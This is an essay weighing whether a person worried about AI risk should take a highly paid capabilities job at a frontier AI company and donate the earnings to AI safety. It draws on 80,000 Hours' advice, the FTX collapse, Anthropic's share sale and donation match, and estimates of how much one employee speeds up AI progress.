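# Taking a high-paid AI capabilities job in order to donate to AI safety: can it be justified?

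## What is proposed, and the test for taking a harmful job to do good

Earning to give means choosing a job because it pays more and donating much of the extra income to effective work on pressing problems. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do more good with their time and money, has promoted the idea for years, mostly to people in fields such as software, finance and medicine. Some people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI have considered taking a well-paid job making AI more powerful and donating the money to people who are trying to make AI safe. Most people who have written about this plan reject it, but some defend it, and the two sides disagree about facts as well as ethics.

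Suppose a software engineer thinks advanced AI has a serious chance of killing everyone. A frontier AI company (one of the few building the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) offers her a job making its next model cheaper to train. The job pays far more than any other she could get. She plans to live on a small part of her salary and give most of the rest to AI safety groups.

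The job is a capabilities role, whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful or the company more successful. A safety role at the same company would aim directly at reducing the risk of catastrophe. The engineer worries that the capabilities role would contribute to acceleration, meaning that very powerful AI would arrive sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. The money she donated to reduce this danger would come from work that increases it.

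Engineers ask about such jobs. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum (effective altruism's main discussion site), argues that no frontier company has outlined a workable way to align AI smarter than humans, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much.

80,000 Hours would not count the engineer's plan as earning to give. Its *Earning to give* defines the practice as one in which a person takes a higher-earning job "that they believe is morally neutral or positive" and donates a large share of the extra earnings, typically 20 to 50 per cent of total salary, to highly effective organisations that are short of funds. The charity's standard example is Jeff Kaufman, who earned to give as a software engineer at Google until 2022, when he left to work directly on detecting future pandemics. An illustration based on his case has a salary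 of $250,000, donations of $125,000 and a "neutral" direct impact. A capabilities role at a frontier company could fund the same donations, but it is doubtful whether its direct impact would be neutral.

The definition depends on what the person believes. An engineer who sincerely thought frontier AI work was harmless would meet it. The engineer in the example does not think so, so she needs an argument for doing harm to bring about a greater good.

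### The general test for harmful jobs

In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, 80,000 Hours considers harmful jobs in general and advises people, by default, to avoid careers whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even when the benefits seem larger. The charity looks at how much harm a job does and in what way, because a rule of never doing harm would exclude every career. Doctors, for example, make mistakes that kill patients, and harvesting crops for vegans kills field mice.

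The charity gives five reasons for its default. One is that the work may violate rights. Almost everyone thinks it wrong to kill one person and use the organs to save five, and a seriously harmful job may break a similar moral rule, such as the rule against deception. A second reason, which appeals to people who care only about consequences, is that harmful work has hidden harms. It can damage the reputation of the worker and of any movement they belong to, weaken their character and motivation, and make the job more acceptable to others who will donate nothing.

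The estimated benefit may also be wrong. An option that looks exceptionally good on a rough estimate probably looks that way partly by luck, so its true value is likely to be lower (statisticians call this regression to the mean). Self-deception adds to the error, and 80,000 Hours urges particular caution when the person choosing stands to gain money, influence or status from the harm. That warning applies fully to the engineer, who would earn a very large salary.

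The fourth reason is moral uncertainty. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, only 23.6 per cent of 931 professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. A consequentialist should still allow for being wrong, and should also want to stay on good terms with people who reject the view. Finally, a similar but harmless job is often almost as good. For example, a person drawn to a deceptive part of finance could go into venture capital instead.

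The default has exceptions. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to protect 1,200 Jewish workers, and few people think he should have refused to run them. To separate such cases from the rest, 80,000 Hours distinguishes four situations a would-be donor might be in.

| Situation | The work | The donations | Take the job? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net harm | Large harm | Small good | No | Killing three people to save one |
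| Net good, arguably impermissible | Smaller harm that breaks a moral rule | Large good | No | Taking one person's organs to save five |
| Net good, permissible | Smaller harm of an acceptable kind | Large good | Maybe, if nothing better is available | Lying to save three lives |
| No real harm | Good | Good | Maybe, if nothing better is available | Saving three lives when one could have saved four |

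The hard part is telling the two middle rows apart. The charity proposes these steps:

1. Compare all the benefits with all the harms, hidden ones included. If the harms are larger, decline the job.
2. Ask whether the benefits are about 100 times the harms, with high confidence, counting only benefits that would not have happened anyway. If they are, they plausibly outweigh the moral objections.
3. If the benefits are between 1 and 100 times the harms, ask whether the job harms people as a means to the good end, whether the losers have not consented, whether it exploits one group, and whether it is unjust. If any answer is yes, it is probably best to decline.

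The figure of 100 is the charity's rough impression of what moral philosophers think. The charity suggests that people with more consequentialist views might accept 10, while people who give more weight to rules and rights might want more than 1,000. A multiple of perhaps 2 to 5 can be enough when the harm is a side effect and not a means to the benefit. Consent also reduces the multiple needed. Winning money from a friend at poker isn't wrong, for example, because the friend chose to play. All these figures are for cases where the size of the harms and benefits is certain, so someone working from guesses should require a higher multiple.

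The article does not apply its steps to AI, but one can apply them to the engineer. Her harm looks like a side effect, since neither her salary nor her donations depend on a catastrophe, and that points towards the low multiples. But nearly everyone alive bears the risk and nobody has asked for their consent, which under the third step is normally enough to advise against the job. She therefore cannot simply claim the figure of 2 to 5. She would have to show either a much larger ratio or some reason why the lack of consent matters less here than usual.

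### The finance example

80,000 Hours estimates the good done by the donations of a person who earns $200,000 a year in finance and gives $50,000 of it to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. The unit of value is the good done by giving one dollar to a random American. A dollar to GiveDirectly, which makes cash transfers to very poor people, counts for at least 20 units. The recipients are about 100 times poorer than Americans, but 80,000 Hours chose 20 to be conservative. Based on GiveWell's 2016 review, it takes the Against Malaria Foundation to be about four times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, which gives 80 units per dollar. The annual donation is therefore worth 50,000 × 80, or 4 million units, enough to save about seven lives.

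The job also does harm. By one rough estimate, finance workers each do some $70,000 of damage a year to the rest of the American economy, or about 30 per cent of their pay. Another estimate, for jobs that make a financial crisis more likely, is $42,000. Dividing 4 million by 70,000 gives about 57, so the charity concludes that the benefits are over 50 times the harms.

Fifty is still less than 100, so the questions about means, consent, exploitation and justice apply, and the answers differ from job to job. Before the financial crisis, some people sold mortgages that they knew the buyers probably could not afford, and hid the risk. The charity thinks donations could not have made this deception permissible. A hedge fund trader who profits at the expense of other willing investors is closer to the poker player. The harm estimates are also averages, and they leave out the hidden harms. An executive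 who oversaw reckless lending may have done more damage than any plausible donation could make up for. Even if a finance job passes the test, it may not be the best choice, since a person with the same skills might do more good by working directly on an important problem.

The favourable ratio also depends almost entirely on the figure of 80. At face value, the worker does $70,000 of damage and gives away only $50,000. The plan works because the harm falls mainly on people in a rich country, while the money goes to people for whom each dollar does far more. The AI engineer can't rely on such a gap, because acceleration and safety work affect the risk of the same catastrophe to the same potential victims. She has to show that the safety work her salary funds reduces that risk by much more than her own work raises it.

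### What changed after FTX

The best-known person to take up earning to give was Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of giving the money away. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and billions of dollars of customers' money went missing. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. 80,000 Hours acknowledged in *Regarding the collapse of FTX* that it had encouraged him to earn to give. It had also held him up as a success, and in *Our mistakes* it called featuring him so prominently "a mistake we deeply regret".

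The charity then revised its advice. 80,000 Hours (2023) reported that it now used Bankman-Fried as a negative example, said more about the risks of harm and corruption, and had become more sceptical of highly ambitious earning to give, though it did not rule it out. It told readers to limit a plan's downsides before pursuing its upsides. It toned down its language about maximising impact, because it thought it plausible that Bankman-Fried's willingness to maximise naively had contributed to the decisions behind the collapse. It also expanded its case against harmful careers.

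FTX is an imperfect guide to the engineer's case, because Bankman-Fried took customers' money, while her job would be legal and her employer would know what she was doing. 80,000 Hours thinks the worry that power corrupts is not a big deal for people earning to give in regular jobs, such as engineering, and applies more to those with a small chance of enormous wealth. An employee with shares in a frontier company could fall somewhere between the two groups. In both cases, though, a person lets the good that future donations will do excuse a risk imposed on people who never agreed to it.

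### The advice on frontier AI companies

80,000 Hours reviews the AI industry separately in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". Some roles, mainly in safety research, governance and information security, may be among the best available for reducing the risk from AI. The great majority of the others seem likely to speed up progress towards very powerful systems, either directly or by making the company more successful. These include business, product, marketing, fundraising and human resources jobs, as well as the research and engineering that make models stronger. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid all these jobs unless they trust the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good".

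80,000 Hours calls it "pretty reasonable" to refuse any work whose primary effect is acceleration, but does not treat this rule as always decisive. The 11 specialists whose views it published in *Anonymous advice* disagreed about capabilities work. 80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. It is also wary of the argument for doing slightly harmful work now for the sake of greater good later, because people can use it to justify unethical acts, but it does not say the argument is always wrong.

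80,000 Hours mentions donations once in its review. It says high pay might let an employee have more impact, for example by giving a lot of it away, but also makes some people stay longer than they think they should. Its article on harmful jobs lists those whose harms are probably too great even for someone who donates, such as factory farming, weapons development, fraudulent medicine and the marketing of gambling. AI is not on the list, which the charity says it did not research thoroughly. A note beneath the list links to the review of AI companies as an example of how hard such judgements are.

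None of these articles contains an explicit verdict on taking a capabilities role to fund AI safety. It is fairly safe to infer that 80,000 Hours rejects the plan, because it recommends earning to give only in neutral or beneficial jobs, advises against careers that a person thinks "might be harmful" as a way to donate, and thinks most jobs at frontier companies probably speed up AI development. The exception for a trusted company does not help the engineer much, because if she trusted the company that far, she would think the job good in itself and would not need the donations to justify it.

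The advice has changed little since August 2024, which 80,000 Hours still listed in September 2026 as the date of the review's last substantial update. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) explained on the EA Forum that events since the first version had made them more concerned about working for these companies. In May 2026 the charity's founder, Benjamin Todd, was still weighing arguments on both sides in *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, and stressed the need to keep questioning one's own motives. 80,000 Hours' 2026 advice page *What should you do next?* urges people who work at frontier companies, or expect to soon, to use their expertise and influence while they have them. It does not mention donating their pay.

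Some critics think 80,000 Hours is too lenient. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called its guidance "very wrong" in an April 2024 episode of its podcast, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*. He thought it was fine to take safety roles at companies doing real safety work. But he estimated that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people were directly advancing the frontier in dangerous ways, and he thought that asking a worried person not to become one of them was asking very little. The host, Rob Wiblin, replied that people whose judgement he respected were "all across the map", and that some thought it insane not to take almost any job at these companies.

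Mowshowitz was arguing against people who take capabilities roles for the experience and connections, but one of his comparisons also applies to donors. He could accept someone who flies by private jet and buys carbon offsets to cancel the emissions, but not someone who flies by private jet to get rich and promises to work for the climate afterwards. An engineer who donates part of her salary every month is more like the first traveller, while one who plans to donate after several years of collecting shares is more like the second. The first comparison holds only if the engineer's donations cancel the harm her work does.

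## Estimating what the donations would achieve

The best argument for the engineer's plan is the size of the pay. Anthropic spent an average of $106,920 a month on each employee in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). An engineer who lived on $125,000 could give away more than a million dollars a year before tax. If a safety researcher costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, the engineer's donations would pay for four. She may also be much better at making models cheap to train than at safety research.

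A defender of the plan can add that some companies match their employees' donations, and that company shares will be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work may need money most. On these figures, the plan funds four people who reduce the risk, and the donor is one of thousands of engineers who add to it. But the estimate needs several corrections, most of which would lower it.

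### Counting only the extra donation

The engineer would have given something anyway, so only the extra donation counts in favour of the capabilities role. This is the amount she gives from that job minus what she would have given from her best harmless alternative. The table is based on the assumption that she keeps $125,000 for living costs in either job, and it leaves out tax.

| Pay at the frontier company | Pay in the harmless job | Given from the company job | Given from the harmless job | Extra donation |
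|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $875,000 | $125,000 | $750,000 |
| $1,283,000 (Anthropic's average cost) | $250,000 | $1,158,000 | $125,000 | $1,033,000 |
| $1,283,000 | $700,000 | $1,158,000 | $575,000 | $583,000 |

If she keeps the same amount for herself in either job, the extra donation is the difference in pay, so the alternative salary matters as much as the frontier company's offer. An engineer who could earn $700,000 in a harmless job has a much weaker case for taking the frontier job than one who could earn $250,000. Anthropic's figure is an average cost across all staff, so one person's offer could be far higher or lower.

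Tax rules also affect how much a donor can give. In *Could this be an unusually good time to Earn To Give?*, The Sailor (2025) asked the EA Forum about leaving the British military for a finance job at £250,000 a year. Marcus Abramovitch, a commenter, put tax at about £95,000 and living costs at £45,000, which left about £110,000 to donate. Another commenter, AGB, replied that British donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, so the same person could give about £185,000 and pay only £20,000 in tax. The United States limits the deduction to a share of income, so an American who tried to give away 90 per cent of her pay would owe tax on part of what she gave.

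All this assumes the donations happen. Abramovitch said he had seen a "shocking" number of people who were supposedly earning to give but gave little, particularly to AI safety. That is one person's impression, but it is a reason to count donations only once they have been made.

### Salary, shares and the company match

The engineer can give away salary as she receives it. Equity (shares or rights to shares received as pay) is harder to turn into donations. It usually vests over several years, meaning she earns it in stages and loses the unvested part if she leaves. Even vested shares may be impossible to sell for a time, and their price can fall while she waits.

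Anthropic, for example, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It sold 980 million at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. A holding worth $1 million at the opening price had lost more than a fifth of its value by then.

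Employees could do little about it because they could not sell their shares freely. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reported that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day and another 35 per cent after the company published its 2026 results. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

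More shares will come onto the market as these restrictions end. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) counts about 1.6 billion shares that insiders could sell within 76 days of the IPO, and another 1.7 billion just after the annual results. If many holders sell at once, the price may drop just as employees become free to donate. The timetable is public, though, so buyers may already have allowed for these sales. Pau's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that employees of the AI chip maker Cerebras who held on to their shares lost heavily when the price fell in the six months after its IPO.

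The value of employees' equity at Anthropic's flotation could also mislead someone considering a job now. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplies all outstanding employee options and restricted stock units by the offer price of $83, which gives about $232 billion, or an average of $44 million per employee. This is a gross value, and employees have to pay to exercise options and owe tax on their gains. More importantly, much of the value comes from the company's growth since the early employees joined, at least 400 of whom hold $100 million or more. A new employee would receive shares priced for a company already worth over a trillion dollars, and could not expect similar growth.

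The donation match also favours people who joined early. Canelakes found in plan documents filed with the prospectus that Anthropic gives three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each share pledged by newer employees. Anschell (2026), in *Preparing for a Flush Future*, traced the limits through an old job advertisement and an unofficial wiki. People who joined before 2025 could apparently have up to half of their equity matched at three to one, and later recruits up to a quarter at one to one.

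Suppose an employee who joined in 2022 and a new recruit each give away equity worth $1 million. The company matches $500,000 of the earlier employee's gift at 3 to 1, adding $1.5 million, so charities receive $2.5 million. It matches $250,000 of the new recruit's gift at 1 to 1, adding $250,000, so charities receive $1.25 million.

Even that quarter might not be entirely additional. Theodore Ehrenborg advised The Sailor to take the finance job, partly because the person hired instead would probably not donate much. That assumption is weaker at Anthropic, where about half the staff take part in the donation programme. If the engineer declined, the company might hire someone else who pledged shares and received a match, though that person might not give to AI safety.

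### What another dollar would buy

The flotation that makes employees rich will also soon increase the money available for charity. The news site TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's company fund, its employees' pledges and the match on those pledges were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. Canelakes recalculated the total at about $144 billion after the price fell. The company fund, called the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, holds 5 per cent of the company's shares. Employees had pledged about $23 billion, and the match would add about $53 billion.

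These totals leave out the largest promise. Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the offer price. A month earlier, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued it at $79 billion, using the last private share price. The pledge isn't legally binding, and the founders have not settled who will receive the money or when. Another possible source is the OpenAI Foundation, whose 26 per cent stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in February 2026 (Anschell, 2026).

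Anschell estimated that the whole effective altruism movement has historically given about $1 billion a year. The blogger Nan Ransohoff, who works at Stripe, estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, a 2026 EA Forum post, puts the figure at around $50 billion and warns that too few projects are ready to use it.

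These forecasts cover donations to every cause. Employees of AI companies have already begun giving large sums to global health, and *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* mentions one such commitment of at least $10 million. Anthropic's own fund could support people whose jobs AI affects, or give money directly to particular groups. Still, AI safety is such a small field that even a few per cent of the new money could transform it.

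Each additional dollar usually does less good as funding grows, because donors fund the best projects first. Anschell thinks it plausible that doubling the funding of a cause would halve the value of the next dollar. If every doubling had that effect, a dollar would do a fifth as much good at five times today's funding, and the engineer's extra $1,033,000 would do only as much good as about $207,000 does now. The harm done by her work would not shrink in the same way, so it would be harder for her to reach the multiples that 80,000 Hours asks for.

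Anschell's rule is a guess, and it may be too gloomy. New organisations could create more good uses for money. The promised billions may also reach charities slowly. Many donors will put their shares in donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax benefit but set no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". If most of the promised money stayed in such funds for a decade, the engineer's million dollars a year would still matter.

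But safety groups may need people more than money. Abramovitch argued that £110,000 a year would not achieve much, since it generally pays for less than one full-time post at an AI safety organisation once overheads are included. He thought AI governance groups would much rather have a good operations manager than the money. Stephen McAleese disagreed, saying that £110,000 from one donor could be valuable and that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, cost only about £500,000 a year. Abramovitch replied that MATS had probably spent about $4.65 million. Part of Abramovitch's objection would not apply to the engineer's larger donations, because they could fund several posts. But the donations would achieve less if the groups could not find good people to fill those posts.

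Anschell expects earning to give to become less valuable and recommends moving into direct work now, especially founding organisations that can use a lot of money well. A commenter, Noah Birnbaum, thought there was already a shortage of grantmakers, the people who decide which projects to fund. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". An engineer with the judgement to evaluate safety projects, or the ability to run one, might therefore do more good in such a job than through her extra donation.

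Money may stay scarce in areas that other AI donors cannot or will not support. Anthropic's match covers only 501(c)(3) charities, which face legal limits on lobbying. Anschell therefore expects gifts to 501(c)(4) groups, which can lobby much more, to become relatively more valuable. He says the same of donations to political candidates, but the law caps how much each person can give to a campaign. Someone earning $250,000 can already reach many of those caps, so earning a million dollars would help little there. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* also raises the worry that donors with AI shares could make the groups they fund less willing to call for a pause in AI development.

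### When the money would arrive

Jeff Kaufman, the donor in 80,000 Hours' standard example, saw that Anthropic employees with values similar to his might soon have a great deal to donate. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025), he considered using his savings to give more than usual before their money arrived. A $100,000 gift adds 10% to a group's budget of $1 million, but only 1% if that budget grows to $10 million.

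Kaufman cited a prediction market whose median date for Anthropic's IPO was June 2027, and a possible valuation of $300 billion. The company went public seven months before that date, at about five times that valuation.

His argument supports giving early, but it doesn't by itself support taking a better-paid job. Kaufman could donate money he already had, whereas the engineer would have to earn it first. If she starts work in early 2027, her first substantial gifts will arrive at about the time longer-serving employees become free to give. If her shares vest evenly over four years, she will not own the last of them until 2031. She could give some of the money sooner by donating her savings now and rebuilding them from her new salary, but this helps less if more of her pay comes as shares.

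Delaying donations is even worse if the danger comes soon. Money given to safety research achieves nothing if it arrives after a catastrophe, or too late to hire and train anyone before one. The Sailor considered building up wealth before AI took over most office work, then using it to help people who had lost their livelihoods. Abramovitch replied that on such a timetable there were only five to ten years to solve the problems of AI safety and governance, so people should donate and work on them now. The Sailor accepted that the plan made sense only for someone fairly optimistic about making AI safe. The engineer fears that AI may kill everyone, so she can't defend waiting on those grounds.

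### Mission hedging

The timing of equity could be an advantage because of "mission hedging", which means investing in whatever does well when the problem one cares about gets worse. For example, a climate charity might hold shares in oil companies so that it has more money if the world burns more oil. Similarly, a donor worried about AI might hold shares in AI companies, which would probably be worth most if AI advances fastest.

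Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. A donor can hold AI shares, which will be worth $200,000 if it advances quickly and $50,000 if it advances slowly, or a broad fund worth $125,000 in either case. Both have the same average value. But suppose also that a dollar does three units of good if AI advances quickly and one if it advances slowly. Donating the shares would then do an average of 325,000 units of good, against 250,000 for the fund, because the shares are worth more when each dollar does more good.

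The hedge depends on that difference in usefulness. In the fast future, thousands of Anthropic employees and perhaps the OpenAI Foundation would also be richer, and there would be less time to spend the money. If a dollar did only half a unit of good in that future, the AI shares would average 75,000 units and the broad fund 93,750. Someone who wants to support AI safety might do better with money that does not depend on AI shares, because it would still be there if those shares crashed and left other donors poorer.

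Even if the hedge works, it is a reason to own shares rather than to take the job. Before the flotation, working for Anthropic was one of the few ways an ordinary person could get a stake in it. Now the engineer can take a harmless job and buy shares with part of her savings. As a commenter on *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* observed, the technology giants are very large compared with philanthropic investments, so her purchase would hardly affect the company, whereas her work might. The job would still give her more shares than she could afford to buy, along with a modest match. But the larger holding is part of her higher pay, so the extra donation already includes it.

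## Estimating the harm of the work and comparing it with the donations

An engineer who would earn $1 million a year at a frontier company and $250,000 in a harmless job could donate an extra $750,000 a year by taking the frontier job, to be weighed against the harm she does there. Nobody can measure that harm directly. At best, we can work out how one employee could make a catastrophe more likely, guess the size of the effect, and estimate what it would cost to undo.

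### How one employee adds to the risk

The main harm is lost time for safety work. More staff or money can't always make up for it, because some problems have to be solved in stages. Expert 3, one of the 11 people (out of 22 asked) who answered 80,000 Hours' anonymous survey, gave an example. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most mental work) and 10 years with it, and humanity would survive for only 5 years after building AGI. Half the problem could be solved in those 5 years. The other half would take 10 years of work before AGI is built, and capabilities work reduces the time available by bringing AGI sooner.

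The engineer's work could also speed up other companies, because rivals hurry when they fall behind and learn from each other's discoveries. Anthropic appears to take this risk seriously. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. But AI companies also compete for the same chips, staff and investors, so one company's success may slow another down.

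Capabilities work can also speed up the field by attracting investment, since better models make better products, which bring in money to train the next models. Even safety work can have this effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control, but 80,000 Hours thinks it arguably sped up the whole field too.

Some capabilities roles do much more harm than others. 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models contributes most to acceleration, that better algorithms may also contribute a lot, and that fine-tuning finished models or building applications contributes less. Expert 6 in the survey named more efficient training of large models as the biggest category of work likely to bring general AI closer, and advised people to avoid it unless it clearly helped safety or came with careful safeguards. The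 engineer's job is to make the next model cheaper to train, so her work would be among the more harmful kinds.

### Would someone else do it anyway?

Many people apply to frontier companies, so the engineer might say that her refusal would change nothing. If the next candidate would do 90 per cent as much, the engineer would be responsible for only the remaining 10 per cent.

80,000 Hours finds this argument weak. Companies do not choose perfectly, but an offer is still some evidence that she would do the work better than the next person. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case another good applicant means more work gets done. The candidate she displaces might also join a rival, so the industry would still gain an engineer. 80,000 Hours adds that common-sense morality gives her a strong reason not to do harmful work herself, even if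 someone else would do it.

The more she earns, the more she can donate, but the less plausible it is that she is easy to replace. A company that pays someone $1 million presumably doubts that the next applicant would do nearly as well. Pay is only a rough guide to this, though, because some of it at these companies reflects a rise in the share price rather than the scarcity of a particular person's skills.

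An engineer who worries about AI safety might still be a better colleague than one who doesn't. Eevee (2023), in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, preferred that people concerned about safety fill the existing capabilities teams, but also thought it seemed morally wrong for engineers with plenty of other options to choose that work.

### How much difference one person makes

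Expert 8 in the survey thought that one more person would hardly matter. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more would be an increase of 1 in 6,000. Expert 10 agreed that one engineer or researcher usually has a small effect. Both thought that other benefits could easily outweigh that effect, but they meant the skills and influence a safety-minded person would gain, not donations.

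Expert 9 replied, in effect, that the average is misleading. Talent in the field is extremely concentrated, and the best researchers and engineers individually account for large amounts of progress. Most NeurIPS authors also do not work on frontier models. Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate of hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people is a better starting point, and someone who can earn $1 million a year is probably not typical even of that group.

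A small share of a very large harm can still be large, so it helps to put the share in terms of time. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula devised by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Suppose a company has 1,000 equally productive researchers and hires one more. Its research labour rises by 0.1 per cent, and the formula gives a rise of about 0.055 per cent in the pace of software progress. Over a year, that brings the company's progress forward by about five hours. If the new researcher is as productive as 20 of her colleagues, the gain is about four days. The formula leaves out any effect on rivals and investors.

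These figures describe a company where people do the research, but by late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of it. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

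People's work must have sped up by much more than that, because research also depends on computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making staff work four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that doubling the pace of progress, and sustaining that pace as discoveries get harder, may require speeding up researchers tenfold, which she compares to each of them living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

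If AI speeds up all 1,001 researchers equally, the engineer still supplies about a thousandth of the labour, so the formula still gives five hours. Each of those hours now contains about twice as much progress as before, so by that measure her effect has doubled, not grown tenfold.

Her effect could also shrink if AI systems increasingly do research by themselves, because they would add to the total labour and reduce her share of it. Computing power may also limit progress more than labour does, in which case an engineer who arrives without extra chips would add less. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became faster would buy more computing power for their experiments, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to under 50 per cent.

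Timing is the stronger reason to think the harm has grown. Expert 8 believed that bringing AI forward at the time of the survey did little harm to safety compared with the benefit of being well placed when the critical period came. In November 2026 Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration would give superintelligence within a year. That forecast may well be wrong, but if the critical period is that close, the five hours are lost from the time when safety researchers can study models very like the dangerous ones and governments most need time to react.

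### Could faster progress be safer?

Some people doubt that acceleration is harmful. They argue that faster progress now makes later progress more gradual. Computing power keeps growing even if AI research slows down, so researchers who held back now might later have a great deal of it unused, and AI could then improve very suddenly. Expert 6 made a similar point about money, saying that companies that spend more on training now have less room to increase their spending suddenly later. OpenAI has used the argument too, but as 80,000 Hours notes, its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also pursued large ventures to expand computing power, which would make a later jump bigger.

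*What are your thoughts on the argument that advancing capabilities could help*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the objection that this argument relies on guessing which obstacles researchers will meet, and in what order, in both capabilities and safety. The evidence from Anthropic makes that guess harder to defend. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. An engineer who joins now would probably speed up progress that is already fast.

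Another argument is that a careful company should lead, because otherwise a careless one will. 80,000 Hours accepts that this could justify helping an unusually responsible company even if this makes powerful AI arrive sooner. Expert 9 called people who act on such views "extremely irresponsible". Expert 11 thought a capabilities role at a large company could do good if the employee built trust between the leading companies. But they also said that someone whose brilliant idea would bring general AI forward by six months should probably not tell their employer, advice the engineer could hardly follow while doing the job well.

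*When capabilities work is the safe bet* applies the same reasoning to kinds of AI. If large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are easier to make safe than whatever might replace them, improving them makes it more likely that the first superintelligence will be the safer kind. However, according to the post, the outcome may be very hard to influence because so many people already work on language models.

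Even the companies' own leaders see a case for slowing down. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on the pace of frontier development. A company can consistently want both to stay ahead and to have everyone slow down, and its lead might give it more say in an agreement. But to count that influence as a benefit of her own work, the engineer would need evidence that her work strengthened the company's position more than it intensified the race.

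### What it would cost to cancel the harm

In 2026, a commenter on LessWrong suggested that employees of AI companies pledge part of their pay to safety causes to offset the harm of their work. The commenter asked whether the share needed to make their impact "net out even" was 1, 10, 50, 100 or 200 per cent, or more. The table applies each of those figures to the engineer's $1 million salary.

| Share of pay needed to cancel the harm | Cost per year | Extra donation ($750,000) divided by the cost |
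|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | 75 |
| 10% | $100,000 | 7.5 |
| 50% | $500,000 | 1.5 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | 0.75 |
| 200% | $2,000,000 | About 0.4 |

The commenter favoured a pledge of 10 per cent, reasoning that spending on capabilities was perhaps 1,000 times spending on safety and that the ratio might fall to 10 to 1 if every employee took the pledge. This is too optimistic, because AI companies spend much of their money on computing power rather than pay. If pay were a fifth of the total, the pledge would bring the ratio down only to about 50 to 1. The calculation also covers only funding for safety work, so it does not show that donating 10 per cent would offset the harm of anyone's work.

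Another commenter guessed that breaking even would require donating about 100 per cent of pay on average, with a lot of variation. They thought a unit of safety work probably does 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities work does harm, but that safety work is so hard to buy with money that most of this advantage disappears. If this guess is right, the engineer's plan fails, because her $750,000 would offset only three-quarters of the harm she does.

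The result depends heavily on how much useful safety work a donation buys. At $250,000 each, her extra donation would pay for three safety researchers. If a unit means a year of one person's work, and the three did work of ordinary quality that would not have happened otherwise, they would do 60 times as much good as she did harm. With the guess of 100 per cent, the ratio of good to harm is 0.75 instead of 60, which implies that money buys only about one-eightieth as much useful safety work as in this simple calculation. That may be too pessimistic for a donor who knows of a good team that is about to run out of money, but about right for one who gives to groups that already have more money than good applicants.

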